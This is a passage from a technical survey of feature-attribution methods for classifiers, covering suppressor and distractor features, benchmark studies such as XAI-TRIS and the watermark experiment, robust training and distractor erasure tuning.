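An M-plot shows the classifier's average output for inputs that share a given value of one feature. FIRM, the feature importance ranking measure, is the standard deviation of that average across the dataset. Both average over the other features conditional on the feature being scored, whereas partial dependence treats them as independent of it.

In the Gaussian example, f subtracts k x₂ from x₁. Since k x₂ is the average of x₁ given x₂, the average of f is zero for every value of x₂. The activation pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, gives x₂ a score of zero for the same reason.

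An M-plot of f* is flat for any distractor in any dataset, by the tower property. Conditional Shapley values include the M-plot's comparison between knowing Xⱼ and knowing nothing, but they also include comparisons in which other features are already known, and a suppressor's attribution comes entirely from these.

The general result holds for probabilities but not always for decisions. The blood test in the earlier example is right 95% of the time on fresh samples and 65% on old ones. If only 10% of patients have the disease, a positive test means a 68% chance of disease on a fresh sample but only 17% on an old one, so the best decision for old samples is always "healthy". The average output of f* is 10% for both ages, so an M-plot of the probability is flat. But the classifier diagnoses the disease in 14% of patients with fresh samples and none with old ones, so an M-plot of its decisions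 attributes importance to the sample's age, even though age is a distractor.

The zero also depends on the classifier being optimal. If a classifier in the Gaussian example uses the score x₁ and ignores x₂, its M-plot for x₂ has a slope of about 1.012, because x₁ rises with x₂ in the data, and FIRM gives x₂ a score of 0.716. For a classifier with the score x₁ − b x₂, the slope is k − b. The M-plot is therefore flat when the classifier uses the suppressor optimally and steep when it ignores the suppressor, so a flat M-plot does not prove that a classifier ignores a feature.

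### What these methods miss

A method that scores each feature by its own relation to the label cannot find features that are informative only in combination. In the earlier example where the label indicates whether two fair coins match, f* depends on both coins and is always right. But given the value of only one coin, the average output of f* is 0.5, so M-plots and FIRM assign both coins zero importance.

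Martin and Haufe make the same objection to single-feature measures, using the product of two coins coded as 0 and 1. Their example fails with this coding because each coin does predict the product, which can only be 1 if that coin is 1. The objection is correct if the coins are coded as −1 and 1, since the product then depends only on whether they match.

Methods that credit suppressors work well in this case. At an input where the coins match, conditional Shapley values give each coin 0.25, which add up to the prediction's rise from 0.5 to 1. SAGE gives each coin half a bit. Permutation importance also credits both coins, because shuffling either one lowers the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 50%.

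No method can always give every distractor a score of zero and also have its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output. In the coin example, each coin is a distractor by itself, so both scores would have to be zero, but they would also have to add up to 0.5. The Gaussian example has no such conflict, because a method could give the whole 0.499 to x₁.

An M-plot can detect the coins when applied to pairs of features, since the average output given both coins is 0 or 1. But 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and some labels depend on larger groups. Testing pairs also marks the suppressor x₂ as relevant again, because x₁ and x₂ together predict the label better than x₁ alone.

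## What do tests with known informative features show?

Researchers construct the data themselves, as Shah and colleagues did with BlockMNIST, so that they can be certain when an attribution has highlighted uninformative features. Most popular attribution methods give high scores to uninformative pixels in benchmarks designed to contain suppressors. But suppression explains little of the result in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues.

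### Linear data with suppressors

In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues generated images of 8 × 8 pixels with the formula

x = λ₁·a·y + λ₂·d·ρ + λ₃·η.

The label y is +1 or −1, and the signal pattern a has one blob in the upper left corner of the image and another in the lower left. The distractor ρ is a Gaussian random number unrelated to the label, and its pattern d has blobs in the upper left and upper right corners. The noise η is Gaussian and correlated between pixels. The three parts have the same overall size before weighting, the weights λ add up to one, and λ₂ = λ₃.

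The upper left corner therefore mixes signal and distractor, while the upper right contains the distractor without the signal and acts as a suppressor. Nothing in the right half of the image is associated with the label, so Wilming and colleagues count any importance attributed to it as a false positive.

They drew 100 datasets of 1,000 images and varied λ₁ from 0 to 0.08. Even at 0.08, the distractor and the noise each have a weight of 0.46, but linear classifiers trained on 800 images were almost always right. To score an attribution, they used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel gets a higher absolute score than a randomly chosen uninformative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Without any signal, every method was at chance. With a signal, the methods separated:

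| Method | AUROC with a signal present |
|---|---|
| Activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Highest, nearly perfect at λ₁ = 0.08 |
| Correlation of each pixel with the classifier's output | Close behind, but more variable |
| SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition (a related method) | Moderate |
| LIME, permutation importance | Levels off near 0.6 |

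A stronger signal made the classifiers nearly perfect but hardly helped LIME or permutation importance. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation gave the upper right corner, which has no signal, a higher score than the lower left, which has signal and no distractor. Anchors, which searches for a small set of features that keeps the prediction stable, also did badly. The SHAP version in this test accounts for correlations between pixels. Its moderate result fits the earlier Gaussian example, where conditional Shapley values lowered the suppressor's score but not to zero.

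In a harder version, Wilming and colleagues removed the lower left blob, so the distractor covered all eight informative pixels. Precision, the share of high-scoring pixels that are informative, then fell sharply for the methods that attribute importance to suppressors. Part of this drop occurred because there were fewer informative pixels. A random ranking has a precision equal to the share of pixels that are informative, which was now one in eight.

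The activation pattern's success is less impressive than it looks, because a method can do very well on this benchmark without explaining a classifier. The activation pattern scores each pixel by its covariance with the classifier's output, and in these data the informative pixels are exactly those whose covariance with the label is not zero. Wilming and colleagues point out that the covariance with the label alone is enough for an optimal result. Calculating it doesn't involve a classifier. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which use covariances estimated from the training data, gave maps for single images that looked like the dataset average and barely resembled the image.

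### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the approach to non-linear problems. Their images contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four blocks, on a background of noise. There are four problems:

- **Linear:** the image contains a T or an L in a fixed position, and the label says which.
- **Multiplicative:** the same, but the shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it.
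- **Translations and rotations:** the T or L can appear anywhere and in any orientation.
- **XOR:** every image contains both shapes, each either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the label says whether the two signs match.

The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph from ImageNet. Smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, so the pixels around a tetromino carry information about the noise inside it, which makes them suppressors. The benchmark covers sixteen attribution methods and three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. It also includes four baselines that don't use the classifier: the Sobel and Laplace edge filters, random numbers and the image itself.

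The attribution methods often failed to do significantly better than random numbers or edge filters. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, repeated the test on 8 × 8 images. They selected as many top-scoring pixels as there were informative ones and measured precision as the share of the selected pixels that were informative. Averaged over methods and problems, precision tended to be lower on smoothed backgrounds than on white noise. They plotted the drop but did not report a number for it. Removing the correlations from the data before training nearly restored the scores in the best cases, which supports the view that the correlations caused the drop.

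Smoothing the background creates suppressors, but it also gives edge filters an advantage, so the comparison is less even than it seems. The Laplace filter adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. A single pixel that is brighter than its surroundings by h gives a response of size 4h. White noise with standard deviation σ gives responses with standard deviation √20·σ, or about 4.5σ, so the filter amplifies the noise slightly more than the bright pixel. On a smooth background, neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, so the filter barely responds to them but still responds to the sharp edges of a tetromino.

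The XOR problem also makes it unclear which pixels should count as informative. A pixel in the T is brightened as often as it is darkened under both labels, so on its own it carries no information about the label, like one of the two coins in the earlier example. The criterion from the linear benchmark requires each important pixel to be associated with the label, so no pixel in the XOR images would meet it. XAI-TRIS nevertheless treats the tetrominoes as the correct answer and the background as wrong, although pixels of both kinds help only in combination with others. This choice can be defended on the grounds that the two shapes together predict the label and the background as a whole does not, but that defense applies to groups of pixels, and the benchmark scores pixels individually. Wilming and colleagues had expected this difficulty and left a definition for such cases to later work.

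### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The watermarked cats and dogs mentioned at the start come from *Feature salience*, in which Clark and colleagues made three versions of a set of 9,600 real photographs. In the first version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats have a watermark, which makes it informative. In the second, half of each do, which makes it uninformative, and the third has no watermarks. The watermark is a pale logo with some text, always in the same place near the top, and covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels. Clark and colleagues trained convolutional networks on each version, with five random starts for each of five divisions into training and test pictures.

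An optimal predictor would treat the watermark differently in each version. In the informative version, a watermark multiplies the odds of "dog" by four, and its absence divides them by four. In the uninformative version, the watermark's presence or absence doesn't change the odds. In the version without watermarks, a picture with a watermark lies outside the support of the data distribution, so f* is undefined for it.

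The trained networks differed in a similar way. This table gives their AUROC in per cent, which here is the probability that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture:

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Uninformative | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
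| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row had learned to rely on the watermark, since they lost 13 points when it stopped predicting the label. Those in the second row did about equally well on all three test sets. If attributions show what a network has learned, they should differ clearly between these two groups.

Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods to every test picture, with and without the watermark. Four were integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients), and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. The fifth, deconvolution, passes the output back through the network and discards negative values on the way. For each picture, they divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture. A ratio of 2 means the watermark, with 12% of the pixels,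 gets 24% of the importance. The highest possible ratio is about 8.3.

These are the ratios for pictures with the watermark, averaged over cats and dogs:

| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
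| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Laplace filter (no network) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Brightness of the image (no network) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Without the watermark, the same area had an average ratio between 0.97 and 1.24 under all five methods. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied from picture to picture.

Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explains 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark was informative or uninformative during training explains only 2% or 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods can barely distinguish informative watermarks from uninformative ones.

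The second percentage understates the effect of training because it pools pictures with and without the watermark. The large effect of adding a watermark therefore counts as variation that training does not explain. For watermarked pictures alone, the published means and standard errors imply that training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation between these two conditions. So the attributions do respond to what the network learned, but weakly. Under integrated gradients, the ratio is 1.7 for networks that hardly respond to the watermark and only 1.8 for networks that depend on it.

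### Why suppression is not the main cause

An uninformative watermark can be a suppressor, as noted earlier. But a network trained without watermarks could not have learned to subtract them. If suppression explained the high scores, the uninformative watermark should therefore have scored much higher in networks trained with it than in networks trained without watermarks. The opposite happened under all five methods.

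Its high scores may still be partly correct. Uninformative watermarks lowered the AUROC of these networks from 89.8% to 87.1%, so their outputs depended on the unfamiliar logo. A good attribution should reflect this. As with the grey squares used in erasure methods, the training data did not determine how the networks would respond to the logo.

Clark and colleagues got clearer evidence by reversing the usual pixel values, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, and training new networks. These performed about as well as the old ones. The watermark now lowered the area's share of the importance under Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε in all three training conditions. Under integrated gradients, it lowered the share for networks trained with watermarks but had no clear effect for the others. Under deconvolution, it still raised the share.

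Reversing the encoding does not change the information in a picture, so an optimal predictor's gradient changes only in sign and its conditional Shapley values stay the same. But several attribution methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, or by its difference from a baseline of zero, and these products do change. The watermark turns a pixel of brightness x into 1 − w(1 − x), where w lies between 0.2 and 0.4. With w = 0.2, a brightness of 0.4 becomes 0.88, so for the same gradient the pixel's score more than doubles. In the reversed encoding, the same pixel's value falls from 0.6 to 0.12, and its score drops to a fifth.

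Even f* could have large gradients under an uninformative watermark. The watermark reduces the contrast of the pixels beneath it, so a predictor that recovers the original pixels has to restore the contrast, which makes its gradient there 1/w times as large (2.5 to 5 times). A gradient map of f* would then highlight a watermark that covers part of an animal. In the reversed encoding, however, the watermark multiplies the pixel's value by w, which cancels the larger gradient and would leave the product of gradient and value unchanged. Since the watermark lowered the share under methods based on such products, the trained networks probably did not undo the watermark in this way.

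Clark and colleagues describe the cause as salience, meaning that a feature is bright or has sharp edges. Brightness fits the results for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, but edges better explain those for deconvolution, because reversing the encoding leaves the edges in place.

They found a similar pattern when they changed the lightness of whole pictures, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles stored as separate values for hue, lightness and saturation. In the informative version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the uninformative version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The networks trained on the informative version relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 96.8% to 64.3% when tested on the uninformative version.

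Every method except deconvolution gave the lightness values a larger share of the importance in brightened pictures and a smaller share in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The average lightness was about 1/3 in darkened pictures and 2/3 in brightened ones, so the product of gradient and value would double from darkened to brightened pictures even if the gradient stayed the same. Deconvolution gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for networks that had learned to use lightness, as an attribution should if it reflects what a network has learned.

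Clark and colleagues chose a watermark because of a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues. In that study, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark when applied to a classifier of horses and cars, and the watermark was more common in one class. Many people took this as proof that attributions can expose what a network has learned. With the same LRP settings, Clark and colleagues also found high scores for an informative watermark, but uninformative and unfamiliar watermarks got high scores too. The 2019 finding therefore depended on checking how the watermark was distributed between the classes, which the attribution could not show.

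### What limits these tests

A classifier in a benchmark may be worse than the optimal predictor, so a high score for an uninformative pixel may reflect a fault in the classifier. In the linear benchmark, the classifiers got about 60% of their training images right even when there was no signal, so they had fitted chance patterns. In the 2026 version of XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues required a test accuracy of only 80%.

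When the formula for f* is known, researchers can remove this doubt by explaining f* itself. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) nearly did this in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, where they explained a smoothed version of the optimal classifier for a small XOR problem with one suppressor. Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a fitted linear model, all gave the suppressor substantial importance. Poor training cannot explain that result. Researchers cannot run the same test on photographs of cats and dogs, because f* is unknown there.

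The linear benchmark and XAI-TRIS also count a high score for a suppressor as an error, which assumes that important features must be associated with the label. A method that correctly reports the weights of f* therefore loses points. The scores measure how well an attribution finds features associated with the label, so a user who wants to know what the classifier depends on may prefer a method that ranks lower.

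Salience can distort the scores in the other direction. If the informative object stands out from its background, a method that favours bright shapes or sharp edges will find it whatever the classifier does. Clark and colleagues warn that artificial lesions in medical images may inflate attribution methods' scores for this reason, and they call for benchmarks in which the informative features do not stand out. The problem affects existing work, since Gjølbye and colleagues used brain scans with artificial lesions alongside XAI-TRIS. GECOBench (2025) is a text dataset that controls for gender. According to Clark and colleagues, studies using the brain scans and the text data again found that attribution methods assigned importance outside the features known to be informative.

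It is also unclear how far the numbers apply outside the benchmarks. Wilming and colleagues chose the strength and position of their distractor and do not claim that their results hold generally. They recommend that people who use attributions in a particular field run simulations with realistic data from that field. The watermark experiment uses real photographs, but nobody knows which parts of the animals are informative, so the experiment cannot show whether the watermark outranks them. Clark and colleagues also tested only one type of convolutional network, with the attribution methods mostly at their default settings. Other networks or settings might respond more strongly to whether a watermark is informative.

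## Can training make attributions leave distractors out?

Training can make a classifier's attributions leave out many irrelevant distractors, but it can remove a suppressor from them only by giving up the information the suppressor provides. Srinivas and colleagues (2023) study robust training, which makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input. Bhalla and colleagues (2023) propose distractor erasure tuning (DiET), which retrains an existing classifier so that its output stays the same when unimportant pixels are removed.

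### Robustness off the data manifold

The earlier functions f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₁ + 100·x₂ agree on every real input because x₂ is always 0, but g reacts strongly to changes in x₂, which leave the data manifold. Srinivas and colleagues define a measure of this reaction. Let u be Gaussian noise with the same small variance σ² in every feature, and let u_off be the part of it perpendicular to the manifold at x. A model f is off-manifold robust at level ρ if

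E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ.

For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f(x)·u. The noise in each feature is independent and has the same variance, so the average of (∇f·u)² is σ²‖∇f‖². Perpendicular noise affects the output only through the perpendicular part of the gradient, ∇f_off, so the numerator is σ²‖∇f_off‖². As σ goes to zero, the ratio becomes

‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²,

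which is the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. A model is therefore robust to small off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. The share is 0 for f and 0.9999 for g.

With larger noise, the equivalence depends on the manifold's shape, because a long step off a curved surface can land on another part of it.

### Why a uniform penalty removes mostly the off-manifold part

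Robust training objectives treat all directions alike, so it is not obvious why they should reduce the off-manifold gradient in particular. Srinivas and colleagues explain it with gradient-norm regularisation, which adds λ‖∇f‖² to the training loss. The two parts of the gradient are at right angles, so the penalty splits into

λ‖∇f_on‖² + λ‖∇f_off‖².

The training loss depends only on the outputs for real images, so shrinking the off-manifold part of the gradient doesn't raise it. A network needs some gradient along the manifold to give different outputs for cows and camels, so shrinking that part eventually raises the loss.

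A linear model shows this exactly. Suppose training minimises the squared error of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus λ(w₁² + w₂²), and x₂ is always 0. Any positive λ makes w₂ zero. If x₁ has a mean square of 1 and λ = 0.1, w₁ falls by only 9%. In a deep network, the same weights affect both parts of the gradient, so training cannot adjust the two parts separately. Srinivas and colleagues offer this as an argument rather than a proof.

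The argument concerns the data manifold, but a distractor can vary along it. Replacing one realistic sky with another produces another realistic photograph. If the sky is irrelevant, the classifier can still ignore it without increasing the loss, except where chance patterns in the sky fit the training labels. If the sky is a suppressor, using it lowers the loss but raises the penalty. The penalty can conflict with f* even in directions off the manifold, where nearly all of the optimal gradient in the heartbeat example points.

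### Robust networks on photographs

Srinivas and colleagues tested the idea in their CIFAR-10 experiment with gradient-norm regularisation, adversarial training and training on noisy images. They trained networks at many strengths of each method and compared the networks' responses to changes along and off the estimated manifold, which has 128 directions at each image.

They also wanted to compare the networks' gradients with those of f*, but nobody can compute the gradients of f* for photographs. They used the score instead, ∇ log p(x | y), which points in the direction that makes an image more typical of its class. They estimated the score with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. They measured how alike the gradient and the score look with LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on another network's activations.

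All the objectives gave the same pattern as the strength increased:

| Regime | Accuracy | Response to off-manifold changes | Do gradients resemble the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Larger than along the manifold | Little |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | High | Smaller than along the manifold | Most closely |
| Excessive robustness | Falls sharply | Small, and the response along the manifold falls too | Less again |

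Similarity also rose with robustness on ImageNet. On a low-resolution version of ImageNet, it fell again when training was excessive. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that a classifier should not be more robust than the Bayes-optimal one.

The middle regime is a weaker achievement than the definition of off-manifold robustness suggests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an estimated manifold with 128 dimensions leaves 2,944 directions off it. For random changes of a fixed small length within either set of directions, the average squared response is proportional to the squared gradient in that set divided by the number of directions. The responses on and off the manifold are therefore equal when the off-manifold part of the squared gradient is 2,944/128 = 23 times the on-manifold part. A network could be in the middle regime with 90% of its squared gradient off the manifold.

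Similarity to the score is also poor evidence that a gradient leaves distractors out. In the two-feature Gaussian example with c = 0, x₂ is an irrelevant distractor and f* has zero gradient with respect to it. But at the input (0.5, 0.5), the score for z = +1 is 0.625 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, because moving x₂ towards its average makes the input more typical. The score for camel photographs depends on everything about how they look, including their skies, whereas the gradient of f* depends on how the classes' scores differ.

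Another difficulty is that the comparison uses gradients of the logits, the values a network computes before the softmax. Adding the same function h(x) to every logit changes their gradients but not the predicted probabilities. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, and suggests that robust classifiers resist this because the attacks used in training depend on the gradients. However, adversarial training does not constrain h either, since its loss also depends only on the probabilities. The resemblance between robust gradients and the score must therefore come partly from how networks learn.

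The handwritten digits with an added letter "A" give more direct evidence because the distractor is known. Adversarial training made the network relatively less sensitive to the letter, just as it removed the null block from gradient maps on BlockMNIST. But the letter and the null block are both irrelevant distractors.

Later work supports the link between robustness and off-manifold behaviour. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) finds that the set of all inputs a network confidently assigns to a class has fewer dimensions in more robust networks. However, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, added training noise that stays on the manifold, which improved performance on new data when the manifold was highly curved and did no harm on simpler ones. Some robustness along the manifold can therefore be useful,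 even if too much lowers accuracy.

### Sparse maps and suppressors

Adversarial training usually allows an attacker to change every feature by up to a fixed amount ε. Against a linear classifier, the worst attack shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so putting weight on a suppressor makes the classifier easier to attack.

The cost can be worked out for the Gaussian example with c = 0.8. For each budget, take the linear classifier that makes the fewest errors under attack:

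| Budget ε | Weight of x₂ relative to x₁ | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.01 | 96.9% |
| 0.2 | −0.82 | 96.5% |
| 0.3 | −0.58 | 94.7% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 86.8% |

The best robust classifier does not use the suppressor when the budget is above about 0.39. Its gradient map would show only x₁, as a user might have hoped, but its error rate is four times that of f*. With a small budget, the classifier stays accurate, but its map still includes the suppressor.

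Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer, trained on an objective close to adversarial training with a penalty on the weights. As the training set and the network grow, and the budget and the penalty shrink at matching rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. If several classifiers reach that loss, the limit is one that minimizes the sum of two terms: the average of the absolute gradients added over all features, and a measure of the network's complexity. Penalizing absolute values tends to make many of the values exactly zero, which would explain why the gradient maps are sparse.

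Since the limit has the lowest expected loss, the theorem gives no reason to expect a needed suppressor to disappear. The theorem also assumes that every input in the domain can occur. Only one function then minimises the expected log loss, so the gradient term cannot affect which minimiser is the limit. It can do so for losses such as absolute error, where every output between 0 and 1 is equally good for an input whose two labels are equally likely. The assumption that every input can occur does not hold for photographs, because most pixel arrays never occur.

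Sparsity helps remove features that correlate with the target only by chance. In the earlier example with 1,000 noise features and 10,000 training examples, adding 0.04 times the sum of the absolute weights to the mean squared error would set all but about three of the noise weights to zero. The weight of x₁ would fall only from 0.556 to about 0.544. A penalty on squared weights would shrink the noise weights without making them zero.

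The experiments by Lunk and colleagues suggest that training can make gradients somewhat sparser with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a small limit on the change to each pixel gave sparser gradients than standard training at a similar accuracy. ResNet50s trained on ImageNet followed the same pattern. Limiting the total squared change instead did not increase one of their measures of sparsity, so different kinds of robust training can affect the map differently.

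Larger perturbation budgets reduce accuracy. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training made gradient maps sparser but lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The maps also became less stable in one respect, since they could change noticeably when the network's output hardly changed. Blurring the network's internal activations during adversarial training partly corrected this instability.

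They also showed maps from CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST classifiers to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students' average trust in the classification was 2.02 for standard networks and 3.08 for adversarially trained ones. But the adversarially trained networks made about twice as many errors on both datasets, so a cleaner map can raise trust in a less accurate classifier.

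*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) argues that keeping explanations stable under attack does not guarantee that a model uses the right features. Developers who know which features to exclude can train the model to be less sensitive to those features specifically. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) compares several training objectives that do this. On DecoyMNIST, a set of digits with a planted spurious cue, ordinary training gave an average sensitivity of 497 to the spurious features and 332 to the core ones. The most effective objective reduced these to 0.93 and 39.4. On ISIC, a set of skin-lesion images, the same objective raised the sensitivity to spurious features from 0.42 to 0.90.

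### Distractor erasure tuning

DiET does not require anyone to mark the distractors. Bhalla and colleagues start from a trained network f_b and make a copy, f_v. Each training image x gets its own mask m, and x_s is the image with its discarded part replaced by a uniform colour near the dataset's average. The method alternates between two losses:

L_mask = E[‖m‖₁ + λ₁‖f_v(x) − f_v(x_s)‖₁]

L_train = E[‖f_v(x) − f_v(x_s)‖₁ + λ₂‖f_b(x) − f_v(x)‖₁]

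The first loss favours small masks that leave the output unchanged. The second trains the copy to give the same output for the masked and the full image, while staying close to the original network on full images. The procedure is:

1. Start with f_v equal to f_b and masks that keep everything.
2. Hold the network fixed and adjust the masks until L_mask stops improving.
3. Round the mask values to zeros and ones, keeping a smaller part of each image than in the previous round.
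4. Hold the masks fixed and train f_v on L_train, then return to step 2.

The masks shrink gradually because rounding everything at once would make the training unstable. They also have a lower resolution than the images, so they form connected shapes instead of scattered pixels.

In the theory, a correct mask may change the model's output by at most ε. L_mask replaces this limit with a trade-off between the change in output and the size of the mask. Bhalla and colleagues set λ₁ = 1, and the absolute changes in the class probabilities add up to at most 2. If each kept cell added 1 to the loss, an empty mask would always have a lower loss than a mask with three or more cells. The result must therefore depend on how an implementation scales the mask term and on how far the rounding goes.

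The tests of DiET used ResNet18s, with Hard MNIST and the chest X-rays with added noise patches as data. Each attribution mask's overlap with the true mask is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either. The test was repeated on networks trained to have uninformative gradients. An extra term in their training loss made the input gradient match an arbitrary patch in the top left corner, without lowering accuracy.

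| Method | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays | Hard MNIST, manipulated | Chest X-rays, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 | 0.454 | 0.631 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 | 0.333 | 0.004 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 | 0.158 | 0.000 |
| Input gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| B-cos network | 0.465 | Did not converge | – | – |

FullGrad combines the input gradient with gradients from inside the network. B-cos networks use an architecture designed to make their explanations exact. Because the compared masks are the same size, an overlap of 0.461 means that about 63% of the selected pixels are correct, and 0.821 means about 90%. DiET clearly beat the gradient methods but only matched the B-cos network on Hard MNIST. The comparison also mixes two effects, because DiET's masks describe the tuned network while the gradient maps describe the original.

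The tuning made the network more tolerant of erasure. When Bhalla and colleagues repeated their erasure test on Hard MNIST with the tuned network, the change in the output fell from 0.107 to 0.027. Training with random masks raised it to 0.167.

Bhalla and colleagues also applied DiET to photographs of faces sorted by hair colour, where nobody knows the true mask. DiET's masks highlighted hair in the blonde class, and hair, wrinkles and bow ties in the gray class. The tuned network was 96.0% accurate with 80% of the image masked in the distractor region, and 33.9% accurate with 80% masked in the signal region. They take this as evidence that, for the tuned network, the discarded pixels contain no information about the label. But they had trained that network to do without those pixels, so a new network might still learn something from them.

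DiET needs access to the original network and its training data. In a small test on Hard MNIST, tuning on 1,500 unlabelled images worked nearly as well as tuning on the training set of 8,835. With 95% of each image masked, accuracy was 93.7% after tuning on the smaller set and 96.6% after tuning on the training set.

### The explained model has changed

Robust training and DiET both produce a new classifier, and the attributions describe that classifier rather than the original. Bhalla and colleagues measure the difference by comparing predicted classes. The tuned networks agreed with the originals on 99.6% of Hard MNIST images, all of the chest X-rays and 99.5% of the faces. On masked images, the agreement was 98.7%, 100% and 97.5%. Bhalla and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness, but Sarpong and Commey use the word for whether an attribution reflects what the model does.

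Two networks can give the same outputs on all the data but rely on different features. Suppose every X-ray of a diseased lung also has a marker in the corner, and no other X-ray does. One network could use only the marker and another only the lung. DiET could turn the first into the second and still satisfy L_train. The explanation would then highlight the lung, although the original network had never used it. Starting from a copy of the original makes such a switch less likely, and DiET did find the added noise patch that the chest X-ray network relied on. A stronger check would compare both networks on images where the cues conflict, such as pneumonia X-rays with the patch added.

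The test with manipulated gradients illustrates the same problem. The original network responds to small changes in the corner, and a gradient map correctly shows this. DiET removes the response and highlights the digit. Its result is better for finding which pixels identify the digit, but not for predicting how the original network would react to an unusual corner.

Agreement gives some protection against losing a suppressor. Under Bhalla and colleagues' definition, a suppressor belongs to the signal, so a correct mask keeps it. If tuning removed x₂ from the Gaussian example, the best remaining classifier would agree with f* on only about seven inputs in eight. The much higher agreement in their experiments suggests that DiET did not discard an important suppressor there. However, comparing predicted classes can miss lost information about probabilities. In the first blood-test example,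 a classifier that ignored the sample's age would pass this check but be too confident about old samples and not confident enough about fresh ones.

Other methods change the model too. A B-cos unit multiplies its usual linear response by a power of the cosine between the input and its weights, so it responds strongly only to inputs that resemble the weights. The whole network then computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that depend on the image, and each pixel's term in the sum is its attribution. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts existing networks into this form, and *B-cos LM* (2025) does the same for language models. The attributions are exact for the converted network, but they can still look strange. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) traces grid patterns in the maps to the way the network reduces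 an image's resolution, so the patterns correctly show an unwanted feature of the architecture.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) is closer to DiET in approach. It fine-tunes language models on text with missing words, so that deleting a word no longer creates an unfamiliar input, and argues that occlusion scores are valid only after such training. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) tests a classifier with built-in masking on photographs with swapped backgrounds. The classifier performed better than the unmasked baseline, which mistook a jaybird on a beach for a sea lion. A beach may well predict sea lions in the training data, so the result is evidence about spurious features more than distractors.

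Some methods also limit the change to the model. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) switches off the parts of a convolutional network that correspond to masked pixels, instead of painting over the pixels. The modified network gives the same output as the original on every unmasked image, not only those in a test set. The two can still differ on masked images, where the original has to process the fill colour. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks only to measure distances between images, so it does not have to retrain the classifier it explains.

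The objection no longer applies if the developers deploy the altered network in place of the original, because the attributions then describe the classifier people use. The developers can measure what they gave up by comparing accuracy and predicted probabilities before and after the change.

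## Can an explanation be corrected for distractors?

Several methods can remove a suppressor from an explanation even though the classifier still uses it. A gradient depends only on the classifier, so it doesn't show whether a weight detects the signal or cancels noise. The corrections add this information, usually from correlations between features in the data and in one case from a causal diagram. They work in simple examples, but most are no longer guaranteed to work in deep networks or on images, and a corrected score no longer shows whether the classifier uses the feature.

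### From weights to patterns

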